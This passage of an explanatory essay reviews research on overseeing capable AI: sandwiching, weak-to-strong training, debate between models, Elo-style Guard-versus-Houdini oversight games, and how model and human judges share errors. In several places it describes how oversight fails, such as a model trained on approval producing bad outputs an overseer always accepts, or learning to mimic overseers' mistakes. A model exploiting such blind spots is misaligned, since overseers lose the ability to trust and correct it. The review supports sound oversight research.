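In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching as a way to test whether an oversight method works. It places a model between two groups of people. Non-experts, who know less than the model about some task, try to get reliable answers from it without experts' help. Experts, who know more than the model, then check the answers to see where the non-experts went wrong. The non-experts stand for humanity overseeing a more capable system.

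Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version with a 52-billion-parameter model. People chatted with it while answering specialised exam questions, or questions about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to read. Existing answer keys replaced the experts.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
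| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The method assumes that non-experts rank below the model and the model below experts. To maintain that order, Bowman and colleagues had to exclude one of the five people they hired for each task from the results. Without the model, the person excluded from the exam task had scored 84% and the person excluded from the story task 89%, both well above the model's best scores. The researchers explain that including them would probably have violated the assumption that participants lack something the model can provide. They also acknowledge that excluding such people makes it harder to notice cases where the model is no help.

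Even for the remaining eight people, the order holds only on average. On the exam questions, the average person scored the same as the model answering directly, but people using the model scored much higher. Part of the gain may have come from asking the model better questions. But participants also learned to trust its facts and distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning, and they sometimes corrected its mistakes. They could correct it only because they were better at some parts of the task, even though the model was better overall.

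The top layer, the expert, is harder to supply for perception. Radiologists could not serve as the experts in a test of race recognition because they barely beat chance at it, but patients' records could take their place, as answer keys did here. Sandwiching therefore needs a source of truth more reliable than the model, but not necessarily a better perceiver. Without either, nobody could tell how many of the experiment's answers were wrong.

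### Labels from a weaker model

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human overseer with a weak model. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

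PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Here "teacher" is the small model's accuracy, "student" is the large model's accuracy after training on the small model's labels, and "ceiling" is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. A student that only copies its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on a range of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between its supervisor's performance and its own performance when trained on correct labels. On the task closest to oversight, predicting which of two replies people would prefer, stronger models supervised by weaker ones usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

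The language models had an advantage because they had already read a lot of text by people who could do such tasks. Burns and colleagues avoided this in an experiment with photographs. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled 40,000 pictures, about 56.6% of them correctly. The students were two newer DINO networks, which had learned from pictures without labels. The researchers froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its internal descriptions.

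| Student | AlexNet's labels | Correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students beat their teacher at recognising objects, although they had learned the objects' names only from its labels. This is good evidence that an overseer doesn't need to perceive everything it wants a model to get right. The overseer's labels can point to a distinction the model already makes, which the model can then apply more accurately than the overseer.

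How well this works depends on the kind of errors the teacher makes. Burns and colleagues compared sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different places. The student could average out random errors and do far better than the labels, but it learned the errors it could easily predict. In the most extreme test, the researchers added the teacher's opinion to each question, which made it trivial to copy. The PGR fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to about 0.002.

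Human errors are often predictable. A model trained on people's judgments of whether a picture shows a cat could learn to recognise cats, or it could learn to recognise pictures that people would call cats. The second rule fits the labels better because it also predicts people's mistakes. Researchers call a model that learns the second rule a human simulator. Burns and colleagues trained large models on labels from smaller ones and found, encouragingly, that larger students copied their teachers' errors less than smaller students did. But they warn that future models may be much better at imitating people than today's large models are at imitating small ones.

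One remedy makes the assumption of a ranking explicit. During training, the researchers also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's. In the largest models, the student's own answers received up to three quarters of the weight. This raised the typical PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest teacher and the largest student. The rule is sensible if the student is usually right when the two disagree. But if a model loses track of the line in a tight spiral and a person traces it correctly, the same rule would reinforce the model's mistake.

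### What disagreement can prove

Later theory links the gain to disagreement between the two models. The reasoning is short if we measure error by the average squared difference, written d². Let f be the true answers, w the teacher's labels and s the student's answers after training. Assume that the student settles on the answers closest to w among all those it can give. Assume also that the answers it can give form a solid shape without dents, as in the proof of Blackwell's theorem, and that f is one of them. The lines from s to w and from s to f then meet at a right angle or a wider one, so by Pythagoras' theorem

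d²(f, w) ≥ d²(f, s) + d²(s, w).

The student's error is therefore smaller than the teacher's by at least the amount they disagree. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a related result for models that output probabilities, again under certain assumptions. It finds that the main limits come from the weak model and the training objective, and advises against training the strong model for too long on weak labels.

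The ranking comes from the assumption that f is among the student's possible answers. Suppose that two equally common kinds of picture look identical to the student but not to the teacher, who correctly labels one kind 1 and the other 0. The student has to give both the same answer, and 0.5 is the closest it can get. The teacher's error is then zero and the student's is 0.25, so their disagreement, also 0.25, now measures how much worse the student does than the teacher.

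The guarantee therefore covers any student that can express the truth, whatever its size or average score. A model that can identify race from X-rays but can't count rings in a picture may meet that condition for one task and not the other. If we only know that the student and its teacher disagree, we can't tell whether the student meets the condition.

### One score for each side

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, make the strongest use of a single scale. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, who oversees, and a usually more capable Houdini, who tries to defeat the oversight. Each gets an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players have. With scores E_G and E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

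1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equal scores give each side a 50% chance, and a Guard who is 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

A model's score as Guard may differ from its score as Houdini, and both may differ from game to game, but each depends only on the model's general score. The general score is the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. As the general score increases, the Guard or Houdini score stays at a fixed low level until the general score passes a threshold, then rises in a straight line until it reaches a ceiling.

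They applied this to four games, including a debate in which the Guard is the judge and the Houdinis are the debaters. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, models with higher general scores were better judges but not better debaters. On another set, general ability made little difference to either role. They also calculated how often a chain of overseers would succeed if each model checked a somewhat stronger one. With 400 points between the first overseer and the final model, debate would succeed 51.7% of the time, barely better than chance.

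An Elo score can summarise results well and still predict individual contests badly. For example, one Guard might always catch fakes with the wrong shadows but never those with the wrong reflections, while a second Guard does the reverse. If one Houdini makes only shadow errors and another makes only reflection errors, each of the four players wins half of its games, so they all get the same score. The formula then predicts a 50% chance for every pairing, even though the winner of each is certain. The scores would not help someone choose a Guard for the Houdini that makes shadow errors.

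Engels and colleagues call Chatbot Arena, the source of the general score, a reasonably reliable but imperfect measure, and suggest that it may partly reflect how well models suit human preferences. If people sometimes prefer a convincing answer to a correct one, scores based on their votes will carry that error into any calculation about oversight. All four games used text, so the study gives no evidence that one score would predict how well a model checks images.

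### A debate about a digit

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two equally capable models argue before a human judge. Each model tries to win, and exposing the other's errors helps it do so. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy, and the judge can reach correct verdicts on questions too hard for the judge to answer alone.

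They tested the idea with handwritten digits. The judge was a small network trained to recognise a digit from only six or four of its bright pixels, chosen at random. Both debaters saw the whole picture. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing one bright pixel at a time. They could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them. The table averages the results of games where the honest debater moved first and games where the liar did.

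| Pixels the judge sees | Random pixels | Debate, liar free to change claim | Debate, liar commits to one claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| Four | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

In the last column the judge chose between two digits rather than ten, but each picture was played in a separate game for each of the nine possible lies, and it counted as a win for the liar if any lie succeeded. Making the liar commit to a digit in advance made a large difference, because otherwise the liar could use each new pixel to support whichever wrong digit it fit best.

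The experiment's rules guarantee the ranking. The debaters see every pixel the judge sees, so their information is at least as useful as the judge's for every decision. The judge can read each of its pixels perfectly, and its only disadvantage is that it doesn't see the rest. Irving and colleagues describe this as replacing a debater who "thinks better" with one who "knows more".

The liars' wins were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The researchers think this happened because the rules let debaters show the judge only bright pixels. The decisive evidence that a digit is not an 8 would be a dark pixel where an 8 is bright, and an honest debater could not show it.

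### Evidence that the judge cannot perceive

Now suppose the judge can look at the decisive evidence but cannot tell what it shows. Two debaters disagree about the race of the patient in an X-ray. The honest one points to a patch of lung where a model finds a strong signal, but the patch looks ordinary to the radiologist who is judging. The other debater can point to the same patch and claim the opposite. If the radiologist's impression is the same whichever debater is telling the truth, the verdict will be right half the time.

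Debate can sometimes do better, even when nobody can see the pattern. In the invented pictures of static from the discussion of adversarial examples, the average of 10,000 pixels revealed the class, although each pixel was almost useless on its own. Showing the judge six pixels would not work, because about 4,900 of the 10,000 point to the wrong class and a liar could choose from those. But the debaters can argue about the total. Alice states the sum of all the pixels. If Bob objects, she states the sum for each half of the picture, and he says which half is wrong. They keep halving the disputed part until one pixel is left, which takes at most 14 rounds. The judge only has to check that each pair of sums adds up to the previous sum, and then read that pixel. If Alice lied about the total, at least one of her two sums must also be false at every step, so Bob can keep picking a false one until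 they reach a pixel whose value she misstated.

Irving and colleagues describe this procedure for averages and other large computations. In theory, debate between perfect players lets a judge who can only do quick calculations settle any question in PSPACE, a very large class that includes finding the best move in a board game of limited length. With the static, an overseer can therefore verify a sum without perceiving the pattern.

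However, the debate shows only that the sum is positive. The judge also needs pictures of known class as evidence that a positive sum means one class and not the other. Similarly, an X-ray classifier computes its score by adding and multiplying numbers, so two debaters could in principle settle what the score is, but they would need records of other patients to settle whether it is right about this patient.

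The procedure also requires an explicit rule for combining the evidence. Irving and colleagues say it works perfectly when the rule is a simple operation like addition, but may fail when an argument depends on concepts the judge can't understand and nobody can formalise. They suggest rewarding a debater who admits that a question is beyond the judge and can defend that claim. Such an admission would be the best possible result for a signal that the judge can't perceive and nobody can break into steps, and much safer than a confident verdict.

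Debates with human judges have had mixed results even when the evidence is easy to read. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that earlier one- or two-turn debates, about the kind of stories Bowman and colleagues used, did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In its own experiment, debaters can quote the text and the judge can ask questions between turns.

### When a single order is good enough

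Ranking perceivers on a single scale is often a reasonable approximation. Feng and colleagues found that when two language models forecast the same events, one usually came close to dominating the other. A small and a large model from the same family, like those Burns and colleagues used for language tasks, probably have similar relative strengths and weaknesses, so their average scores predict fairly well which should check the other. Average scores are less useful for comparing a person with a model on images, because which of them is more accurate depends on the type of distortion or the generator used to make a fake.

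The approximation also gets worse when training rewards a model for getting an overseer's approval. Suppose an overseer judges 99% of a model's outputs correctly and always approves the other 1%, which are bad. Before training, 99% accuracy is a fair summary of the overseer. But if the model can produce this kind of bad output at will, and more easily than good outputs, training can make it much more common, and the overseer will still approve it. A single score is therefore safer for choosing between finished systems than for choosing an overseer to train a model.

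The other defence is that overseers don't need to perceive a signal if they can check what follows from it. People who couldn't judge the depth of a robot's hand could judge it when the scene included white lines. In Bowman and colleagues' study, participants who had no time to read a story asked the model for quotations, then searched the text for them. Someone who doubts a model's count of 106 rings can ask it to number each ring on the picture, then check one small area at a time.

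This works if the overseer can perceive the consequence and the model can't easily produce it without getting the answer right. The numbered rings meet both conditions, because a missed ring has no number. A quotation meets them only in part. It proves that the story contains those words, but another page may contradict them, and a reader with five minutes may never find that page.

The available check on a classifier that predicts race from X-rays is to compare its answers with patients' records. About 400 randomly chosen records are enough to estimate its accuracy to within five percentage points. That estimate can justify relying on the classifier for similar patients, as long as nobody has since retrained it on an overseer's approval. But a radiologist can't use the estimate to tell whether the classifier is right about a particular patient.

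## When do a person and a model together catch more than either alone?

A hospital with both radiologists and a diagnostic model can use both. If neither dominates the other, each can supply information that the other can't. But using both doesn't always help, even when nobody misuses the information.

Of the two detectors described earlier, A catches half of the fakes and never raises a false alarm, while B catches every fake but also flags half of the genuine items. Out of 100 fakes and 100 genuine items, someone who runs both still can't tell 50 of the fakes from 50 of the genuine items. If she must call each item "fake" or "genuine", using both detectors is no better than using only the one whose errors are less serious for her. If both kinds of error are equally serious, she gets at best 25% of the items wrong.

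Now suppose she can also refer any item to a laboratory that is always right, at a cost of 0.1 per item. With A alone, she trusts its alarms and refers the 150 items it doesn't flag, for an average cost of 0.075. With B alone, she refers the 150 items it flags and trusts it on the rest, for the same average cost. With both, she refers only the 100 doubtful items, for an average cost of 0.05. Adding the second detector therefore cuts her cost by a third, although it didn't help when she had only two options.

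De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021) show in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* that this pattern is fairly general. They consider someone who knows how reliable each source is but not how often the sources err together, and who wants the best result she can guarantee. If there are two possible truths and two possible actions, she should follow the best single source and ignore the others.

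In one example, half of the patients have Covid and half have flu. A cough occurs in 90% of Covid cases and 50% of flu cases, and a fever occurs in 50% of Covid cases and 90% of flu cases. A Covid treatment is worth 30 to a Covid patient and −20 to a flu patient. Treating everyone who coughs is worth 0.5 × (0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) = 8.5 on average, and no rule that also uses fever can guarantee more without knowing how often the two symptoms occur together. If there is also a flu treatment with the payoffs reversed, giving the Covid treatment to patients who cough and the flu treatment to patients with a fever guarantees 17, compared with 15 for either symptom alone. A doctor who knew how often the symptoms occur together might do better still, but people who combine a radiologist with a model often lack that kind of knowledge.

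An organisation can also benefit from keeping two perceivers without combining their reports, as Wang (2026) explains in *Complementary Information Sources*. Suppose a hypothetical detector C catches 75% of fakes and flags 25% of genuine items. Neither A nor B dominates C, but someone who has both, and picks one once she knows how much each kind of error matters, never does worse than someone who has C. Tossing a coin to choose between A and B would give exactly C's hit rate and false-alarm rate, and picking the better one is at least as good as tossing a coin. Wang proves that a set of sources can match a rival source for every decision only if choosing among them at random, with some fixed odds, dominates the rival.

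### How much one judgment adds to another

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure what a signal V could add to decisions D that somebody has already made:

added value = R(D ∪ V) − R(D).

R is the best expected payoff a person could achieve with the information in brackets if she knew how often each report occurs with each true state. D ∪ V means she has both D and V. For the two detectors, payoffs are negative costs. If she can only say "fake" or "genuine", adding B to A raises the best expected payoff by −0.25 − (−0.25) = 0. If she can also refer items, adding B raises it by −0.05 − (−0.075) = 0.025. The added value therefore depends on the decision as well as on the two perceivers.

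To estimate R from real data, Guo and colleagues train one program to predict the truth from D alone and another to predict it from D and V. Each program then gives the answer with the best expected score, and the researchers compare the two average scores. The score is 1 − (d − ω)², where d is the stated probability and ω is 1 if the condition is present and 0 if it is not. Someone with no information about the 200 items would earn 0.75, someone with either A or B would earn 0.833, and someone with both would earn 0.875. Each detector alone therefore provides two thirds of the gain from having both. These shares need not add up to 100%, because two sources can partly repeat each other.

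The researchers applied the measure to chest X-rays, using radiologists' written reports and five image models trained on about 12,000 pictures. The ground truth came from two blood tests, so neither the radiologists nor the models supplied the answers. The reports and each of the five models added value to each other. This is good evidence that, at least for this question, the radiologists and the models each picked up something the other had not. The result is weak evidence of who reads X-rays better, because the reports came from hospital records and were not written to predict a blood test.

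Guo and colleagues reanalysed deepfake judgments from an earlier experiment with more than 5,000 people. They defined the total available value as what someone could achieve by combining the people's answers, the AI's predictions and seven visible features of each video, such as blur or a flickering face. The AI's predictions alone provided about 65% of that value, and the people's own answers about 15%. After people saw the AI's prediction, their final answers provided only about 30%, though they would have reached 65% by repeating the prediction.

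The seven features suggest where people and the AI differed. Knowing whether a face flickered would have improved people's answers more than the AI's, so people were making less use of that clue. By the same measure, the AI was making less use of whether the video showed somebody with dark skin. People had some information to add, but most of the loss came from how they used the AI's information.

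### Patients who look the same to an algorithm

People can also add information that no one gave the model. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) tested this with patients who came to an emergency department with bleeding in the gut. Hospitals calculate a risk score for such patients from nine facts, including pulse, haemoglobin and whether they have fainted. If all nine are the same for two patients, any program that uses only those facts must treat them alike. A doctor might send one home and admit the other after learning, for example, that the second takes blood thinners, which the score doesn't include.

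The test pairs up such patients and swaps the doctors' decisions. If the doctors know nothing beyond the nine entries, a swap should remove errors about as often as it adds them. Among 1,000 pairs with identical entries, swapping would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in 2. In the other 956, it would have made no difference because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome. Forty-four coin tosses would almost never split 42 to 2, so the doctors were clearly using other information.

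They did this although they were no more accurate than the score. In hindsight, 55% of their decisions were right, compared with 60% for a rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1. Both the doctors and the rule caught nearly all the patients who went on to need urgent treatment, die or return to hospital within a month, but the doctors admitted more people who turned out not to need it. A hospital that looked only at accuracy might have replaced the doctors with the score and lost what they knew.

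One weakness is that the doctors' decisions could affect the outcomes, since only admitted patients can get urgent treatment on the ward. Alur and colleagues argue that the problem is limited, because a different specialist usually decided on treatment and because they counted patients who were sent home and had to return.

Most patients have few exact matches. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of these patients into 669 groups with identical entries, most with only a handful of members. Groups this small are enough to show that doctors add information on average, but not to show for which patients. X-rays can't be grouped this way because no two are identical.

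In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) therefore use a looser standard, algorithmic indistinguishability. A group of cases is indistinguishable to a class of models if no model in the class can do much to separate the sick from the healthy within it. Formally,

|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α for every model f in the class,

where X is the input, Y is the truth, α is a small tolerance, and the covariance covers only cases in the group. If an expert's judgment Ŷ does vary with Y inside the group, a simple prediction from that judgment has a lower squared error than any model in the class, by at least 4Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α. Suppose that half the patients in a group are ill, that no model can tell them apart at all, and that a doctor is right about 70% of both the ill and the healthy. The covariance is 0.1, so the doctor's judgment reduces the squared error by at least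 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21.

They applied this to eight leading models that detect collapsed lung tissue in X-rays. All eight answered "yes" for 148 of 500 X-rays, so their answers could not distinguish patients with a collapse from those without one in that group. The published percentages imply that 42 of the 148 patients had no collapse. Three radiologists correctly cleared 18, 20 and eight of them, but missed 17, 29 and seven of the 106 real cases. The radiologists had information that the models' answers lacked, but replacing the models' answers with a radiologist's would have reduced total errors by only one for the first and third radiologists, and increased them by nine for the second. As with A and B, the extra information would be more useful to a hospital that could order another scan when the radiologist and the models disagree.

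The study's ground truth was the majority vote of five other radiologists looking at the same pictures. If radiologists share a habit that has nothing to do with collapsed lungs, it would count here as expertise. The emergency-room result doesn't have this problem.

### Why teams often do worse than their better half

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. On average, the teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

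The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One research group used the same design for two tasks and found the gain in one and the loss in the other.

| Task | People | AI | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
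| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's recommendation. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI, while people who can barely do the task have no basis for overruling it. This explanation fits the figures, but the experiments were not designed to test it.

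Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and its October results look similar. Teams did better than people alone (g = 0.53, from 1,955 comparisons) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35, from only 171 comparisons, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself). Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although other differences between the studies could explain that.

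Evidence is mixed on whether explaining the AI's answers helps. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect of explanations, whereas the 2026 one found that they were associated with larger gains over people alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a 2025 reanalysis of the 74 papers behind the 2024 results, offers a possible reason. Teams that received explanations tended to do better than either the person or the AI alone when people also learned whether their answers had been right. Without that feedback, explanations were associated with worse results than the better of the two achieved alone.

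Explanations may also help more when they highlight information that people tend not to use. Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to estimate house prices, then to revise their estimates after seeing an AI's. They used two equally accurate models, but one had two extra facts about each house that people saw only as meaningless numbers. That model reduced people's average error by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the other. Adding a standard explanation of its estimates made no difference. When the researchers also highlighted where the model had information that people tended not to use, the reduction rose to 6.9 points.

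Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose that a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer. The researchers worked out how this procedure would have performed on ten existing datasets, which cover skin lesions, deepfakes and news headlines, among other things, and contain more than 41,000 human judgments. In all ten, it would have been more accurate than giving one person AI advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

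The advantage comes from what happens after a disagreement.

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases in which person and AI disagreed | 21% | 13% |
| Correct final answer when a person received AI advice | 34% | 80% |
| Correct final answer when a second person decided | 71% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their first answer whether or not the AI was right. A second person who had no first answer to defend sided with the AI much more often. As a result, accuracy rose by about eight points where the AI was right and fell by about four where it was wrong.

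The comparison flatters the procedure somewhat, because it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, whereas the advice condition used only one. It also doesn't guarantee a result better than the AI's. If the three judgments are independent and people are right with probability h and the AI with probability m, the procedure is right with probability

hm + h²(1 − m) + hm(1 − h).

When people and the AI are each right 80% of the time, using a second person to break ties gives an accuracy of 89.6%. But on a set of hotel reviews where people scored 51% and the AI 87%, the same method would give about 70%, because a tiebreaker who is nearly guessing often rejects the AI's correct answers.

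The 47% in the table also shows that people and AI share some mistakes. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person agreed with the AI more often than not.

Adding more people doesn't solve this problem. In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026) gathered ten judgments on each of 36 manipulated videos from one collection. Individual viewers wrongly called the videos authentic 54.7% of the time, but majority votes missed 72% of them. Voting makes a group more accurate on cases that most people judge correctly and less accurate on cases that most people get wrong.

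Mixing people and models helps if their errors differ. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for about 2,100 written cases, in which mixed groups beat groups of only people or only models. Adding one model to a group of people improved the group's diagnoses, and so did adding one person to a group of models.

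### When the second judge is another model

People are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use one model to check another. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied how much such checking depends on the two models making different mistakes.

Chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA) uses the same formula as error consistency, κ, but calculates observed and expected agreement differently. It counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and takes the models' confidence into account.

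For each multiple-choice question, observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew one at random according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is how often they would agree if they were unrelated and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of p and q, and each question has n options, expected agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/(n − 1).

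Suppose two fully confident models each get 70 of 100 four-option questions right and fail on the same 30. Expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If they always choose the same wrong option, CAPA is 1. If they always choose different wrong options, observed agreement is 0.70 and CAPA is (0.70 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.375. But κ is 1 in both cases. Whether the wrong answers match matters for oversight because a checker that reaches a different wrong answer will still flag the first model's answer.

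Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them. This is partly because better models resemble good judges, but the link remained after the researchers allowed for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, one Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). The researchers call this affinity bias. It can arise without favouritism, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it marks will accept the wrong answer as correct.

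Differences also helped when a weak model labelled training examples for a stronger one. The stronger model gained more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. A copy of the stronger model was trained on correct labels instead. Of the test questions that this copy got wrong and the weak model got right, the stronger model trained on the weak model's labels got 42% right, so it evidently learned something useful from the weak model.

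The most worrying result is that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this by grouping 130 models by their accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice questions and comparing each model with those from other developers in its group. If this trend continues, models used as checkers will share more blind spots with the models they check, just as people find those models' errors harder to spot.

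The trend may not extend to current models or to images. The study used only text questions and models from early 2025 or before, and it found correlations without establishing their cause. Results from 2026 are mixed. Four leading models misread the same word in HumanSightBench, and most of the deepfake detectors that Shykula and colleagues tested tended to get real clips and Grok Imagine's clips the wrong way round, though the detectors' shared training data may explain this better than their ability does. In Athreya and Malladi's silhouette test, two Claude models had nearly equal accuracy but differed widely in how closely their errors matched people's, so models of similar ability don't always make similar mistakes. None of these studies measured whether better vision models make more similar mistakes.

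Even so, a human judge may be worth keeping when a second model is more accurate. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 10 wrong. A second judge answers them independently. Each disagreement goes to the laboratory at a cost of 0.1, and each error that both judges make costs 1. The second judge could be another model, which also gets 10 wrong and has a κ of 0.5 with the first, or a person, who gets 25 wrong.

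| Second judge | Errors that slip through | Disagreements | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar model | 5.5 | 9 | 6.4 |
| Person whose errors are unrelated to the model's | 2.5 | 30 | 5.5 |
| Person who misses half of the model's errors | 5 | 25 | 7.5 |

In the second row, the person makes two and a half times as many mistakes as the similar model but is still the better choice if their time costs less than 0.009 more per question than the model's. In the third row, the person is equally accurate but shares more of the first model's errors, so the second model is the better choice. The results from Berger and colleagues suggest that the third row may be common. But on the Grok Imagine clips, where untrained viewers did much better than most of the detectors, a person would have been far more useful than another detector of the same kind.

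## How should perception be tested when neither side dominates?

Whether a person or a second model makes the better checker depends on which mistakes each makes, and researchers seldom publish enough to tell. Often they don't describe how they tested the people. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 reports that introduced sets of questions about pictures. Of these, 52 gave no human score, and another 28 gave one without saying how many people it was based on. Only one mentioned a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution.

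### Matching the conditions

These details can determine whether people or machines score higher. Kang and colleagues took 960 questions from ten existing tests, reduced each to two answer choices, and put them to 100 people online. They varied how long people saw the picture and whether people read the question first.

| Picture shown for | Question shown | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | after the picture | 66.9% |
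| 80 milliseconds | before and after | 68.7% |
| as long as they liked | after the picture | 75.8% |
| as long as they liked | before and after | 81.0% |

Thirteen of 20 models beat the people in the first row, but only six beat those in the last. The seven that beat only the first row count as better or worse than humans depending on which row they are compared with, a detail that most reports leave out.

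Even the last row may understate human perception. One of the ten tests, V*, tests perception of small details in large pictures. Its published human score is 98.95%, but people in this study scored 60.6% with unlimited time and the question in advance, when guessing would give 50%. The two scores are only roughly comparable because they come from different selections of questions and different answer formats. The gap is probably because people in this study saw the pictures at a fixed size and could not zoom in.

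Firestone argues that we should deal with each side's limits before we read a difference in score as a difference in perception. One of the three ways Firestone describes is to give the machine a human limit, as Elsayed and colleagues did when they put a layer that blurs images as the eye does in front of their networks. Another is to give people a machine's limit, as Zhou and Firestone did when they made people choose from a classifier's labels. In both cases people and machines had more in common than researchers had thought, although the effects on people were often small.

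The third way is to give each side its own version of the task. An earlier study found that people can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph but suddenly fail when the patch shrinks below a certain size, while networks get worse gradually. The researchers concluded that people rely on distinct features and networks do not, but they had chosen the patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues searched for the smallest patches that a network could recognise, its accuracy dropped just as suddenly.

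Training can also create a gap between human and machine perception. Many classifiers label a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant", which looked like a basic difference from human vision. But networks trained on pictures with scrambled textures, where only shape was informative, learned to rely on shape.

In Firestone's view, one gap remained after all these checks, because poor eyesight, a restricted list of answers and pictures tailored to people could not explain it. Nine networks of a 2018 design did little better than guessing at judging whether two simple shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not reliably above chance after a million. This result is weak evidence about today's multimodal models.

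The conditions to match depend on the purpose of the test. Someone studying what radiologists can perceive should let them zoom, rest and practise. A hospital deciding who will read its scans should test radiologists on its own screens, at both the start and end of a shift, because that is how they will work. For general use, Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first, giving them as long as they like, and using the same items and answer options for people and machines. The options matter because people's accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points when the researchers restored the original choices of up to five answers.

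Researchers should publish the conditions they choose. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, already calls for the number of people tested and the resources they could use. Developers also cannot save money by replacing the human participants with a model. When Kang and colleagues asked 12 models to predict people's answers under each viewing condition, the models' accuracy varied by at most three points between conditions, while people's varied by 14.

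### Answers that come from neither side

HumanSightBench includes only questions that people get right, which favors people. Using models to build a test can favor models instead. For *PerceptionRubrics*, Wei and colleagues had three leading models describe each picture and revise one another's descriptions. They discarded every picture on which the models failed to agree, and people only checked the remaining descriptions. When models disagree, at least one is probably wrong, so this rule probably removes many of the pictures that models find hardest.

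Human labels have a worse problem when a model detects more than the people who wrote them. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 patients have a tumour, and a panel of radiologists finds 80 of the tumours with no false alarms. One model copies the panel exactly, and another finds the same 80 tumours and 15 more.

| | Accuracy against the panel's labels | Accuracy against the truth |
|---|---|---|
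| Model that copies the panel | 100% | 98% |
| Model that finds 15 more tumours | 98.5% | 99.5% |

The panel's labels put the worse model first, because they count each extra tumour as a false alarm.

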